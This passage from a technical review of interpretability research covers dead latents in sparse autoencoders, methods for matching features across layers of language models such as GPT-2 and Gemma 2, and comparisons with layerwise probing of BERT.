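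Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. The expected share of latents whose value is never positive at the start of training is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 activations. When $\gamma$ is 1, almost no latents are dead for this reason. The share rises to 20% when $\gamma$ is 5 and 39% when $\gamma$ is 15. It can't exceed 50%, because about half of all random directions point towards the mean.

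Many more latents die with TopK, because the same few have the largest activations on every input. The formula for the dead share becomes $\Phi(t_K - C/\gamma)$, where $t_K$ is the value that a share $K/M$ of a standard normal distribution exceeds. With $M = 8{,}192$ latents and $K = 64$, the formula gives a dead share of 94% at $\gamma = 5$ and 98% at $\gamma = 15$.

The team tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents that were dead before training was 0.82 when "dead" meant never positive and 0.89 when it meant never in the top $K$. In artificial data where they set $\gamma$ directly, the number of dead latents always rose with $\gamma$.

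Training can revive some of these latents. Those that lose the competition to stronger latents recover once the stronger ones shrink. AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, speeds this up. Latents with permanently negative values recover only once the dictionary's bias has learned the mean, which can take too long to be practical. Subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand solves most of the problem. In ESM3, a protein model, this reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to almost zero. The remaining cases arise where the variance is concentrated in a few directions, and equalising it across directions removes them.

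In this study, the share of dead latents changes most clearly with depth in ESM3, where it falls from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones with identical settings. For language models, Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries on a layer near the middle of each network and could always find settings that left no dead latents. Outliers can therefore make the share of dead latents vary between layers, but the study doesn't show that this happens in dictionaries trained on language models.

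Dead latents in Bloom's GPT-2 set are also concentrated in early layers, but this could be because the fixed penalty affects short vectors more. Bloom considers many dead latents a sign that the penalty is too strong. After Bloom published the set, someone pointed out an error in the code for the method meant to revive dead latents. Bloom now attributes the scarcity of dead latents in later layers to using fewer latents than before. The SmolLM2 suite, trained with AuxK, reportedly has no dead latents at any of its 30 layers, so a high share of dead latents in early layers is not a general property of language models.

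### Waking "dead" latents

The share of latents that appear dead also depends on how many tokens the researcher tests. If we treat tokens as independent, a latent that is active on a fraction $p$ of them has a $(1-p)^N$ chance of never activating in a sample of $N$ tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of appearing dead in a sample of 8,192 tokens and almost no chance in a sample of a million. A latent active on one token in ten million still has a 90% chance of appearing dead in a sample of a million.

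Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of latents were dead in some Gemma 2 dictionaries, far more than the 1.2% that Ye and colleagues found in one middle-layer dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They then tried to activate 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia's data classed as dead, drawn evenly from all layers and from residual stream and MLP dictionaries:

1. They used the two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, to find the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses.
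2. A language model read the resulting descriptions and wrote 150 sentences that might activate the latent.
3. The team combined the listed tokens at random into another 1,450 sequences of different lengths.
4. They ran all 1,600 prompts through Gemma 2 and counted the latent as revived if any of them activated it.

This activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9.1% of the MLP latents. Most of the "dead" latents in the residual stream sample could therefore activate, but the test text had not triggered them. A change in the share of dead latents from one layer to the next could partly reflect how often the test text contains inputs that activate them.

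The result doesn't show that the revived latents do anything useful in ordinary text. 73% of them activated on a prompt that contained only the start-of-text marker and one token. In ordinary text, only one token per document is in that position, and it has almost no context. Sentences written by the language model revived only 12%. Some of the revived latents may represent rare words, while others may respond only to the unusual activations at the start of a text. To tell them apart, a researcher could place the same token in the middle of natural sentences and check whether the latent still activates.

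The low figure for MLP latents is also ambiguous, because the latents may really be dead or the prompts may have been worse. Both output-based methods look for tokens that a latent affects. In the earlier tests, descriptions based on those tokens matched the effects of MLP latents less well than the effects of residual stream latents. Searching a much larger natural corpus for activating text would test the MLP latents without relying on those tokens.

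## Following features from one layer to the next

Suppose the dictionaries for layers 5 and 12 both contain many token latents. Those at layer 12 could represent the same features as those at layer 5, still present in the residual stream, or new features that have replaced them. Counts by layer can't distinguish these cases or show whether features change gradually with depth or in a few steps. To find out, researchers have to match latents across dictionaries. They can't match them by index, because training puts each dictionary's latents in an arbitrary order.

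### Two ways to match latents

One way to match latents across layers is to pair each latent with the one in the other layer's dictionary whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Suppose a latent in layer 5 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and layer 6 has latents with directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.96 and 0.48, so the first layer 6 latent is the match.

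Matching features by direction requires no text, and it makes sense because a feature that no layer changes keeps its direction in the residual stream. It fails if the model moves a feature to another direction. For example, if layer 6 rotated the plane of the first two entries by 90 degrees, a feature along (0.6, 0.8, 0) would end up along (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarity between the two directions would be zero, so the feature would seem to have vanished.

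The other way is to run text through the model and compare activations. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used four measures for a latent in one layer (upstream) and a latent in the next (downstream):

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two activations rise and fall together.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
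- Sufficiency is the share of the upstream latent's active tokens on which the downstream latent is also active.
- Necessity is the share of the downstream latent's active tokens on which the upstream latent is also active.

Suppose the upstream latent is active on 40 of 1,000 tokens, all of them the word "evidence", and the downstream latent is active on only the 30 of those that appear in text about court cases. Necessity is 1, while sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are 0.75. If all the activations are equally strong, the Pearson correlation is 0.86. Whether these two latents count as a match therefore depends on the measure and the threshold.

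Activation measures still work if a feature changes direction, but they are unreliable for rare latents. Two latents that each activate only once, on the same token, correlate perfectly. Over 10 million tokens, 86% of possible pairs between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small were active together ten times or fewer. Two latents can also respond to the same text without either affecting the other.

### Adjacent layers of GPT-2 small

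Balcells and colleagues applied these measures to Bloom's residual stream dictionaries, which gave them more than six billion pairs of latents in adjacent layers. They say a latent passes through if it has a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent in the next layer, and disappears otherwise. A latent appears if no latent in the previous layer correlates with it that strongly. More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share reached 80% in the later layers.

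One latent that passes through responds to "panic", and the team followed it from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. Its automatic descriptions changed much more than its activations, from "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 to words for a sense of urgency or crisis at layer 4. A researcher who compared only the descriptions might conclude that a token feature had become an abstract one. In another pair, with a correlation of 0.99, one description mentioned cushioning and the other flat surfaces, although the upstream latent responded to "pad" and "pads".

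These descriptions also influenced the main result, because an experimenter used them to set the threshold. The experimenter read pairs of descriptions, judged whether they meant the same thing, and adjusted the threshold until it settled at about 0.95. If inaccurate descriptions made equivalent latents look different, the threshold is too strict and the share of new latents is too high.

A latent could also seem to disappear because the next layer's dictionary fails to represent a feature that is still there. The feature should then show up in the reconstruction error. The team projected the next layer's error onto the directions of the latents that had disappeared and found no sign of the missing features. They suggest that these features had split or merged. But the test would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction.

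Some latents seem to combine earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia has two upstream neighbours, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia. Both have a necessity of at least 0.999, so the Estonia latent is almost never active unless both are. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. They also found OR-like cases, such as a layer 1 latent for "Life" that is active whenever either of two more specific upstream latents is.

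The comparison with logic gates is loose, because each measure checks only one direction. A true AND gate would also be active whenever both inputs are. If two upstream latents are active together on 1,000 tokens, and the downstream latent is active on only ten of those tokens and no others, both upstream latents still have a necessity of 1. For the OR-like cases, high sufficiency doesn't rule out other causes. The published examples also come from the first few layers, so they can't show whether such combinations become more common with depth.

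Other latents become more specialised. A layer 2 latent responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related one in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. A layer 5 latent responds to "special" in several contexts, while one in layer 7 responds to it in the titles of law enforcement officials. These latents come to depend more on context but still depend on the word, so they don't fit a simple progression from tokens to abstract concepts. Specialisation adds to the share of latents counted as appearing or disappearing, even though the later latent detects part of what the earlier one did.

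The team also tested whether upstream latents affect the downstream latents they match. They set an upstream latent to zero, kept the rest of the activation the same (including the reconstruction error), and measured the change in the downstream latent. On average, the change was larger for more similar pairs, though the relation was weak. The test may understate the real effect, because another upstream latent with the same role can keep the downstream latent active.

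### What a missing match means

Two dictionaries can differ even when the model's activations are the same. As a sparsity control, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched latents between dictionaries for the same model that had the same width but different numbers of active latents. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, 76% of latents had a match when the dictionaries had 512 latents, 72% when they had 4,096 and only 50% when they had 32,768. If half the latents at neighbouring layers have no match, much of the mismatch could come from the dictionaries. These figures can't be used directly to correct the results for GPT-2, which use correlation, but a study of changes between layers needs a baseline of this kind.

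In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions of matched latents in layers 5 and 6. The average similarity of the descriptions was 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs whose directions had low similarity. The most persistent latents were an atypical group, overwhelmingly specific to single tokens such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". This suggests that some token latents in middle layers represent information carried over from earlier layers.

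Persistence may work differently in models that aren't trained on language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) followed latents through 18 layers of a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Of the latents in the first layer, 98.2% were present in at most three layers. The few that lasted longer rarely corresponded to known biology, whereas the most persistent latents in GPT-2 are among the easiest to describe.

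### Matching whole dictionaries in Gemma 2

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired all the latents of two dictionaries one to one. Their method, SAE Match, finds the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between weights. It first multiplies each decoder direction by the latent's JumpReLU threshold $\theta$, because thresholds grow with the length of the model's activation vectors. For two directions of length 1 at an angle $\varphi$, the squared distance is then

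$$\lVert \theta d - \theta' d' \rVert^2 = \theta^2 + \theta'^2 - 2\theta\theta'\cos\varphi .$$

If two features both have a threshold of 2 and their directions have a cosine of 0.9, the distance between them is 0.8. If their thresholds are 2 and 4 and their directions are identical, the distance is 4. The method therefore treats a slightly different direction at the same scale as a closer match than an identical direction at twice the scale. In Gemma 2 2B, this adjustment produced more pairs of features that a language model judged similar from their descriptions.

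Almost no pairs received the verdict "same" in the early layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, so it may not mark a boundary between two stages. The dictionaries they used for layers 0 to 4 have L0 values between 59 and 141, and choosing ones with more even values improved the matching. Uneven L0 values can't fully explain the late rise, because L0 stays between 68 and 77 in layers 5 to 10. The researchers also suggest that early latents may mix several meanings, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

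For latents in layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity to their matches in later layers declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. However, the method can't represent latents splitting or merging, because it gives each one exactly one match, even when no good match exists.

The team also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation from before that layer, replaced each active latent with its match, and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this barely reduced the model's performance, but passing on the previous layer's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well. The test therefore shows that a single layer changes the stream only slightly, and it doesn't establish that the matches are correct.

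Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, asked where each residual stream latent comes from. They compared its decoder direction with those in three other dictionaries, one each for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's attention output and the current layer's MLP output, and found the closest match in each. A close match only in the previous residual stream suggests that the feature was already there, one only in a block's output suggests that the block created it, and close matches in both suggest that the block modified it.

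Laptev and colleagues then ran text through Gemma 2 2B and checked which of these matches were active at the same time as the latent. In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active match. The proportions were fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, more latents had an active match only in the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. They conclude that later layers introduce fewer new features.

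This seems to contradict the 80% turnover in the late layers of GPT-2, but the two results come from different models and define "new" differently. Laptev and colleagues' test requires only a similar direction that is active at the same time, whereas a Pearson threshold of 0.95 requires nearly the same pattern of activation over millions of tokens. The "evidence" latents could pass the first test in a text about a trial but would fail the second. Late layers could therefore inherit most of their directions even if the corresponding latents are active on different tokens.

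Some causal evidence supports the matches by direction. Removing the closest match in the previous residual stream deactivated the later latent more often than removing a random one of the five closest. For matches in the attention and MLP outputs, the two choices deactivated it about equally often, so the evidence that the closest match is the real source is weaker there.

### One dictionary for every layer

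A shared dictionary avoids the need to match features between layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single TopK autoencoder on the residual stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each latent therefore has the same direction at every depth, and the researchers can observe at which layers it is active.

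On a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. The researchers had expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Suppose a latent for medicine is active only at layer 3 on the word "surgeon" and only at layer 7 on a "she" that refers to the surgeon. The variance of its active layer is zero on each token. Across the two tokens, if the activations are equally strong, its average layer is 5 and the variance is 4.

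To measure this, the team treated each latent's activations as a probability distribution over layers. With $L$ for the layer and $J$ for the latent, the total variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(L) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[L \mid J]).$$

The total variance across layers combines the spread of each latent over layers with the differences between latents in their average layer. The spread would be zero if every latent belonged to one layer, but in the Pythia models it made up 54% to 88% of the total. Most latents have no fixed place in the network, which counts against assigning each feature to one stage.

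On a single token, the spread was only about 1% to 10% of a latent's overall variance. So the same direction can be useful at different depths in different texts, without staying active across many layers in any of them.

Larger models generally had more latents active at several layers. This fits the team's other finding that the residual stream vectors of adjacent layers are more similar in larger models. Increasing the number of latents also spread them over more layers, so the sharing isn't just due to having too few latents for each layer to have its own.

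It is harder to interpret why latents stay active over only a few layers on a single token. The dictionaries allow only 32 active latents per vector, so a latent can become inactive because 32 others have become stronger, even if its feature is still present. The model could also move a feature to a different direction between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a learned transformation for each layer that makes its vectors more like those of the last layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar, so changes of direction that the tuned lens can correct are not the main cause.

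### Do layers form groups?

*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) groups layers by the average angle between their residual stream vectors. The procedure starts with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. To choose the number of groups, it finds the largest distance within each group, averages these distances, and uses the fewest groups that keep the average below 0.2. Three groups with largest distances of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.17 would meet this threshold, because their average is 0.19.

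Ghilardi and colleagues found that training one dictionary per group of layers, rather than one per layer, reconstructed the activations nearly as well and cut training compute by up to half. They left out the last layer because its reconstruction errors followed a different pattern, which is evidence of a real change at the end of the network.

There is less evidence of sharp boundaries before that. If the layers formed distinct blocks, groups that followed those blocks should do much better than evenly spaced groups. In Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, FVU was 10.8%, 13.8% and 18.2% with groups based on similarity, and 11.4%, 14.5% and 18.9% with the same number of evenly spaced groups. In the smallest model, the evenly spaced groups increased next-token loss less than the similarity-based groups did. We would expect such small differences if the vectors change gradually, since clustering produces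 groups whether or not the data contain natural boundaries.

The clusters are clearer among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, whose subspaces fall into one group at layers 0 to 4, another at layers 10 to 22 and a third in the last few layers. Sun and colleagues compared these subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. For example, the floor and a wall of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share a line and are otherwise perpendicular.

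The clusters come from the median angle for each pair of layers. Since the method compares whole subspaces, the result doesn't depend on how each dictionary divides a subspace into latents. Layers 5 to 9 belong to neither cluster, so the first change seems to take several layers. With a density threshold of 10%, the clusters were the same but less distinct.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) compares the activation vectors of all 36 layers of Pythia 12B, which gives a third set of boundaries. The table shows the divisions each method suggests.

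| What the method compares | Model | Suggested division | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of residual stream latents | Gemma 2 2B | 0–5, 6–15, 16–25 | Laptev and colleagues |
| Descriptions of matched latents | Gemma 2 2B | change after layer 10 | Balagansky and colleagues |
| Subspaces of dense latents | Gemma 2 2B | 0–4, 10–22, last few | Sun and colleagues |
| Whole activation vectors | Pythia 12B | 1–3, 4–35, 36 | Sawmya and colleagues |

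The first three rows cover the same model and the same suite of dictionaries. Two of them show a change around layer 5, but their starting points for the last stage are about seven layers apart. In Pythia 12B, the middle block covers 32 of the 36 layers. The ends of the network stand out with several methods, but the boundaries inside it depend on what the researcher measures.

### Do early features return near the output?

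Sawmya and colleagues also report that features from early layers disappear in the middle of Pythia 12B and return near the output. If so, features don't simply progress from one type to the next. The team ran the model on 26,074 exam questions and kept the activation vector at the last token of each. They trained dictionaries on selected layers and applied each one to the vectors from all the others.

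Latents from the dictionaries for layers 0 and 2 were active in the early layers, mostly inactive in the middle layers and partly active again in the final layers. Those from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near their own layer. The pattern varied by subject. Latents for history and business stopped activating after layer 3, and their activity rose sharply again at the last layer, while 3% to 4% of the philosophy latents remained active until about layer 11.

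The labels are too weak to establish that these early features are semantic. Each vector comes from the final token of the last answer option, and in the first layers it contains little besides that token and what a few attention steps have added. A language model produced the labels and checked each one on only five activating and five non-activating examples. The researchers then assigned a latent to a subject if the embedding of its label was similar enough to the subject's name. Under this rule, a latent labelled "Comparative Analysis" counts towards history, and one labelled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" counts towards chemistry.

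The dictionaries are also unusual in having only 512 latents for vectors with 5,120 entries, and in allowing only one latent to be active at a time. Of the 512 latents, 211 activated at least once during training. Because one latent must activate on every vector, one will activate even when the dictionary is applied to a layer it wasn't trained on. If the middle layers add a large constant component to every vector, the same few latents could activate on all the questions, and the others would seem to disappear. The others would return if the last layer removed that component, even if the features had been present throughout.

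The researchers call their work primarily descriptive, and they didn't test whether the early latents cause the late activity. They suggest that early and late layers may both capture details of specific tokens. Such a return of token information would fit a network that takes tokens as input and predicts one as output, and it would contradict only the stricter idea that features become steadily more abstract up to the output. The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B show no similar return, since their subspace in the last few layers differs from both the early and middle subspaces.

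## Comparison with layerwise probing of BERT

Years before sparse autoencoders were trained on every layer of a large language model, researchers reported a similar progression in BERT, an older transformer that predicts missing words. They used probes, which learn from labelled examples to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If a probe predicts the property accurately on new text, the activations contain information about it in a form the probe can use.

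### The order of tasks

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight tasks on the 24-layer BERT-large. Each probe receives only the vectors of the words it has to label, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from BERT.

Information may be spread over several layers, so the probe takes a weighted average of all of them, including the embeddings (layer 0). It learns the weights $s_\ell$, which add up to 1, along with the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

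$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell .$$

For the second measure, the researchers trained a series of probes in which probe $\ell$ receives layers 0 to $\ell$. The gain $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, and the expected layer is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 80 with the embeddings alone, 88 with layer 1 added, 90 with layer 2 added, and no higher with later layers added. The expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2)/10, or 1.2. If the probe that receives every layer puts a weight of 0.2 on layer 2 and 0.8 on layer 3, the centre of gravity is 2.8.

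Tenney and colleagues found the same progression by both measures, from parts of speech through constituents, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. This is roughly the order in which older language software ran its processing steps. The table explains the tasks, and its last column comes from *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022), which ranked the 24 gains for each task and correlated the ranks with depth. A value of 1 would mean that every layer adds less than the one before it.

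| Task | What the probe has to predict, for example | Decline of gains with depth (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "sold" is a verb | 0.659 |
| Constituents | "sold the car" is a verb phrase | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | "car" is the object of "sold" | 0.493 |
| Entities | "Maria" is a person | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | "the car" is the thing sold | 0.333 |
| Coreference | "she" refers to Maria | 0.428 |
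| Proto-roles | Maria was aware of the sale | 0.370 |
| Relations | the crack caused the leak | 0.261 |

All eight values are positive, so early layers tend to add the most even for tasks about meaning. For many tasks, Tenney and colleagues found the largest gains in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The two measures therefore place much of the same linguistic information at different depths. The researchers attribute the early gains to the many examples that are easy to guess from shallow statistics. The embeddings alone, before any context, were enough to predict 89% of part-of-speech labels.

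The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the 12-layer BERT-base identify Toronto's semantic role before its correct entity type, which is supposedly simpler. By layer 2 or 3, they label Toronto as the thing being smoked. According to Tenney and colleagues, the entity label changes from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only over layers 3 to 7.

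### What the probe learns by itself

A probe could succeed by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word a random part-of-speech label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "bank" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

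They tested ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. The control accuracy in the last row follows from their other two figures.

| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 predict parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on layer 2, but probes on layer 2 are more selective, by a much larger margin. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in layer 1, which helps the probe memorise. Comparing layers by accuracy alone could therefore favour those near the input.

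Unlike the centre of gravity, the expected layer excludes what a probe can do with the embeddings alone, including memorising a word's usual label, so it is less affected by this problem than raw accuracy is.

Other researchers object to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the control imitates language poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity is misleading. Its method, which queries the model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the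 probe alone.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels scores badly on this measure even if its final accuracy is high. According to the paper, using this measure removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

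Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more likely for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This supports using probes on recent models, but it doesn't test whether the order of tasks found in BERT holds in them.

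### Does the order survive closer tests?

Niu and colleagues tested the order statistically and found that, across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319). The second correlation is weak partly because Tenney and colleagues found nearly even mixing weights for proto-roles and relations, the last two tasks in the order. Perfectly even weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12, regardless of which layers contain the information.

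The expected layer has a similar weakness. It is 12.5 when gains are spread evenly over all 24 layers and much lower when they are concentrated near the input. Since the gain peaks within the first four layers for every task, a high expected layer mostly reflects many small gains in later layers. Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit another account equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through the network and semantic information is spread most evenly. Tenney and colleagues had already reported that semantic information is harder to localise, so the two teams disagree mainly about whether to call this pattern a pipeline.

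A second set of ten tasks gave a similar result. Using scores that Jawahar and colleagues published in 2019, Niu and colleagues correlated each task's best layer with its level (surface, syntactic or semantic) and found a τ of 0.596. Without the two surface tasks, it fell to 0.269. They also built a probe, GridLoc, which learns attention weights for each layer and word, and ran it with 20 random seeds. The correlation was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. But three of the five semantic tasks concern tense or grammatical number, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably syntactic. So a test with those labels could miss a real difference between syntax and meaning.

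GridLoc's results also partly answer Hewitt and Liang's objection. When the team trained GridLoc to predict the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, its attention to prepositions peaked at layer 3.2 on average and its attention to nouns at layer 7.3, although the training labels didn't include parts of speech. The team takes this as evidence that BERT represents parts of speech. However, prepositions are a small set of common words, so a probe that only recognised individual words could produce some of the same pattern.

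Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results but dispute what causes them. They measured how many tokens each example spans and found that the expected layer rises with span length in several tasks. In every range of span lengths, entity labelling had a higher expected layer than dependencies. But dependencies appear to come later in a test set where they all span at least nine tokens and the entities all span three to five.

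By varying the mix of distances, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven tasks. They could not produce the other 96%, so the type of task clearly matters. But part of the apparent progression from syntax to meaning is a progression from short to long context. The same may be true of dictionaries, since the latents of GPT-2 small also depend on more preceding tokens at layer 10 than at layer 5.

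The order may also be less clear within a single task. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch and a multilingual BERT and found that even the information for part-of-speech tagging is spread over different parts of the network.

### A sparse dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, used an early form of the method behind today's dictionaries on the 12-layer BERT. They pooled the activations of all layers and learned one set of directions by sparse coding. For each direction, or factor, they averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer and plotted the result as a curve over depth. They sorted the factors into three levels:

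- Word-level factors peak early and separate the senses of a word. One responds to "left". At layer 0 its strongest activations mix several senses, while at layer 4 they all mean "departed".
- Sentence-level factors peak after layer 6. One responds to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". This pattern accounts for none of its 200 strongest activations at layers 4 and 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.
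- Long-range factors respond to patterns over a longer stretch of text, such as a repeated phrase or the opening of a biography.

The curves support only two of these levels, because sentence-level and long-range factors have similar curves. The researchers separated those two by reading examples. The percentages may also make patterns seem to develop more gradually than they do, because the example texts and pattern names seem to come from layer 8. A factor with a different but equally clear meaning at layer 4 would score zero there. Even so, some patterns were already well established at layer 4, including African names (99%) and descriptions of misfortune (94%).

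Yun and colleagues compared their factor for "left" with supervised methods. They trained a classifier to decide, from the factor's activation alone, whether "left" is a verb. Its F1 score was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger. The test covers a single word, chosen because the factor responds to it, but it shows that a dictionary can find a property that researchers usually look for with a probe. The result also fits the rise in word-sense separation in GPT-2 small, though the separation comes earlier in BERT.

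Yun and colleagues concluded from the smooth curves that strong early features persist to the end of the network with gradually declining weight. Lawson and colleagues, who also trained one dictionary for all layers, found that a latent was often active at only one layer on a given token. The results are compatible, because an average over 1,000 activations at each layer can change smoothly even if those activations come from different tokens.

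### What each method can miss

A researcher who trains a probe chooses the property in advance and needs labelled examples of it. Nobody would have probed BERT for unit conversions, because nobody had a labelled collection of them. Training a dictionary requires no labels, but it tends to find directions that reduce the reconstruction error, whether or not they affect the model's output or interest the researcher.

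Suppose an activation vector has a total variance of 100, and a yes-or-no property moves it by +0.1 or −0.1 along one direction, with both answers equally common. The property accounts for a variance of 0.01, so a dictionary that ignores it loses only 0.01% of the variance, and the sparsity penalty for giving it a latent could easily outweigh that loss. But if the other variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.02, a linear probe will almost never misclassify the property.

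Across layers, probe accuracy therefore measures whether information is available, while the share of latents measures how much of a limited dictionary is devoted to it. Parts of speech could be equally easy to probe at layers 3 and 20 while their share of latents falls from 10% to 1%, because other features account for more of the variance at layer 20. Neither measure shows whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing a direction from the activations.

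Othello, a board game on 64 squares, allows a more direct comparison because the list of moves determines the board exactly. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer transformer to predict legal moves in random games. They then trained linear probes to tell whether each square is empty, the player's own or the opponent's, and the probes' accuracy rose over the layers. In sparse autoencoders for the same model, the latents that best identified a square's state concentrated on corners and edges at layer 1 and included more central squares at layers 2 and 4.

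Du and colleagues also looked for latents that predict whether a piece is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it. They counted latent-square pairs with an AUC above 0.8. Their published lists for one run contain 8 such pairs at layer 1, 45 to 47 at each of layers 2 to 4, and 6 at layer 8. The lists for a second run contain 19 at layer 1, more than 30 at each of layers 2 to 4, and 17 at layer 8.

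The probes' steady improvement can't be compared directly with the dictionaries' peak in the middle layers, because the first is for the state of the squares and the second is for stability, for which Du and colleagues report no probe. The stability scores may also reflect something simpler. A corner piece can never be flipped, so a corner counts as "stable" as soon as someone plays there. The two highest-scoring latents at layer 2 do best on corners, and may only detect that the corner is occupied. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability latents may combine simpler features of this kind. Training a stability probe at each layer, and testing both methods on squares away from the corners, would make the comparison fair.

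Earlier work on Othello models shows more clearly what sparse autoencoders can miss. Du and colleagues cite Neel Nanda's finding that a linear probe can recover the board state. They also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which, according to its title, sparse autoencoders find only 9 of 180 board-state features. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

### Why BERT need not share the late stage

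BERT predicts hidden words at their own positions and can use the text on both sides. In "Maria sold the car", a next-token model has to predict "the" at the position of "sold", while BERT has to predict "sold" there if that word is hidden. Late features in BERT may therefore help to identify the word at the current position, but BERT's training does not require them to promote the next one.

The training objective could also affect what the deeper layers encode about language. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about linguistic properties?* (2022) compares objectives, including predicting only the first character of a hidden word. Its starting hypothesis is that tasks with little linguistic content make the deeper layers less likely to acquire meaningful information about language.

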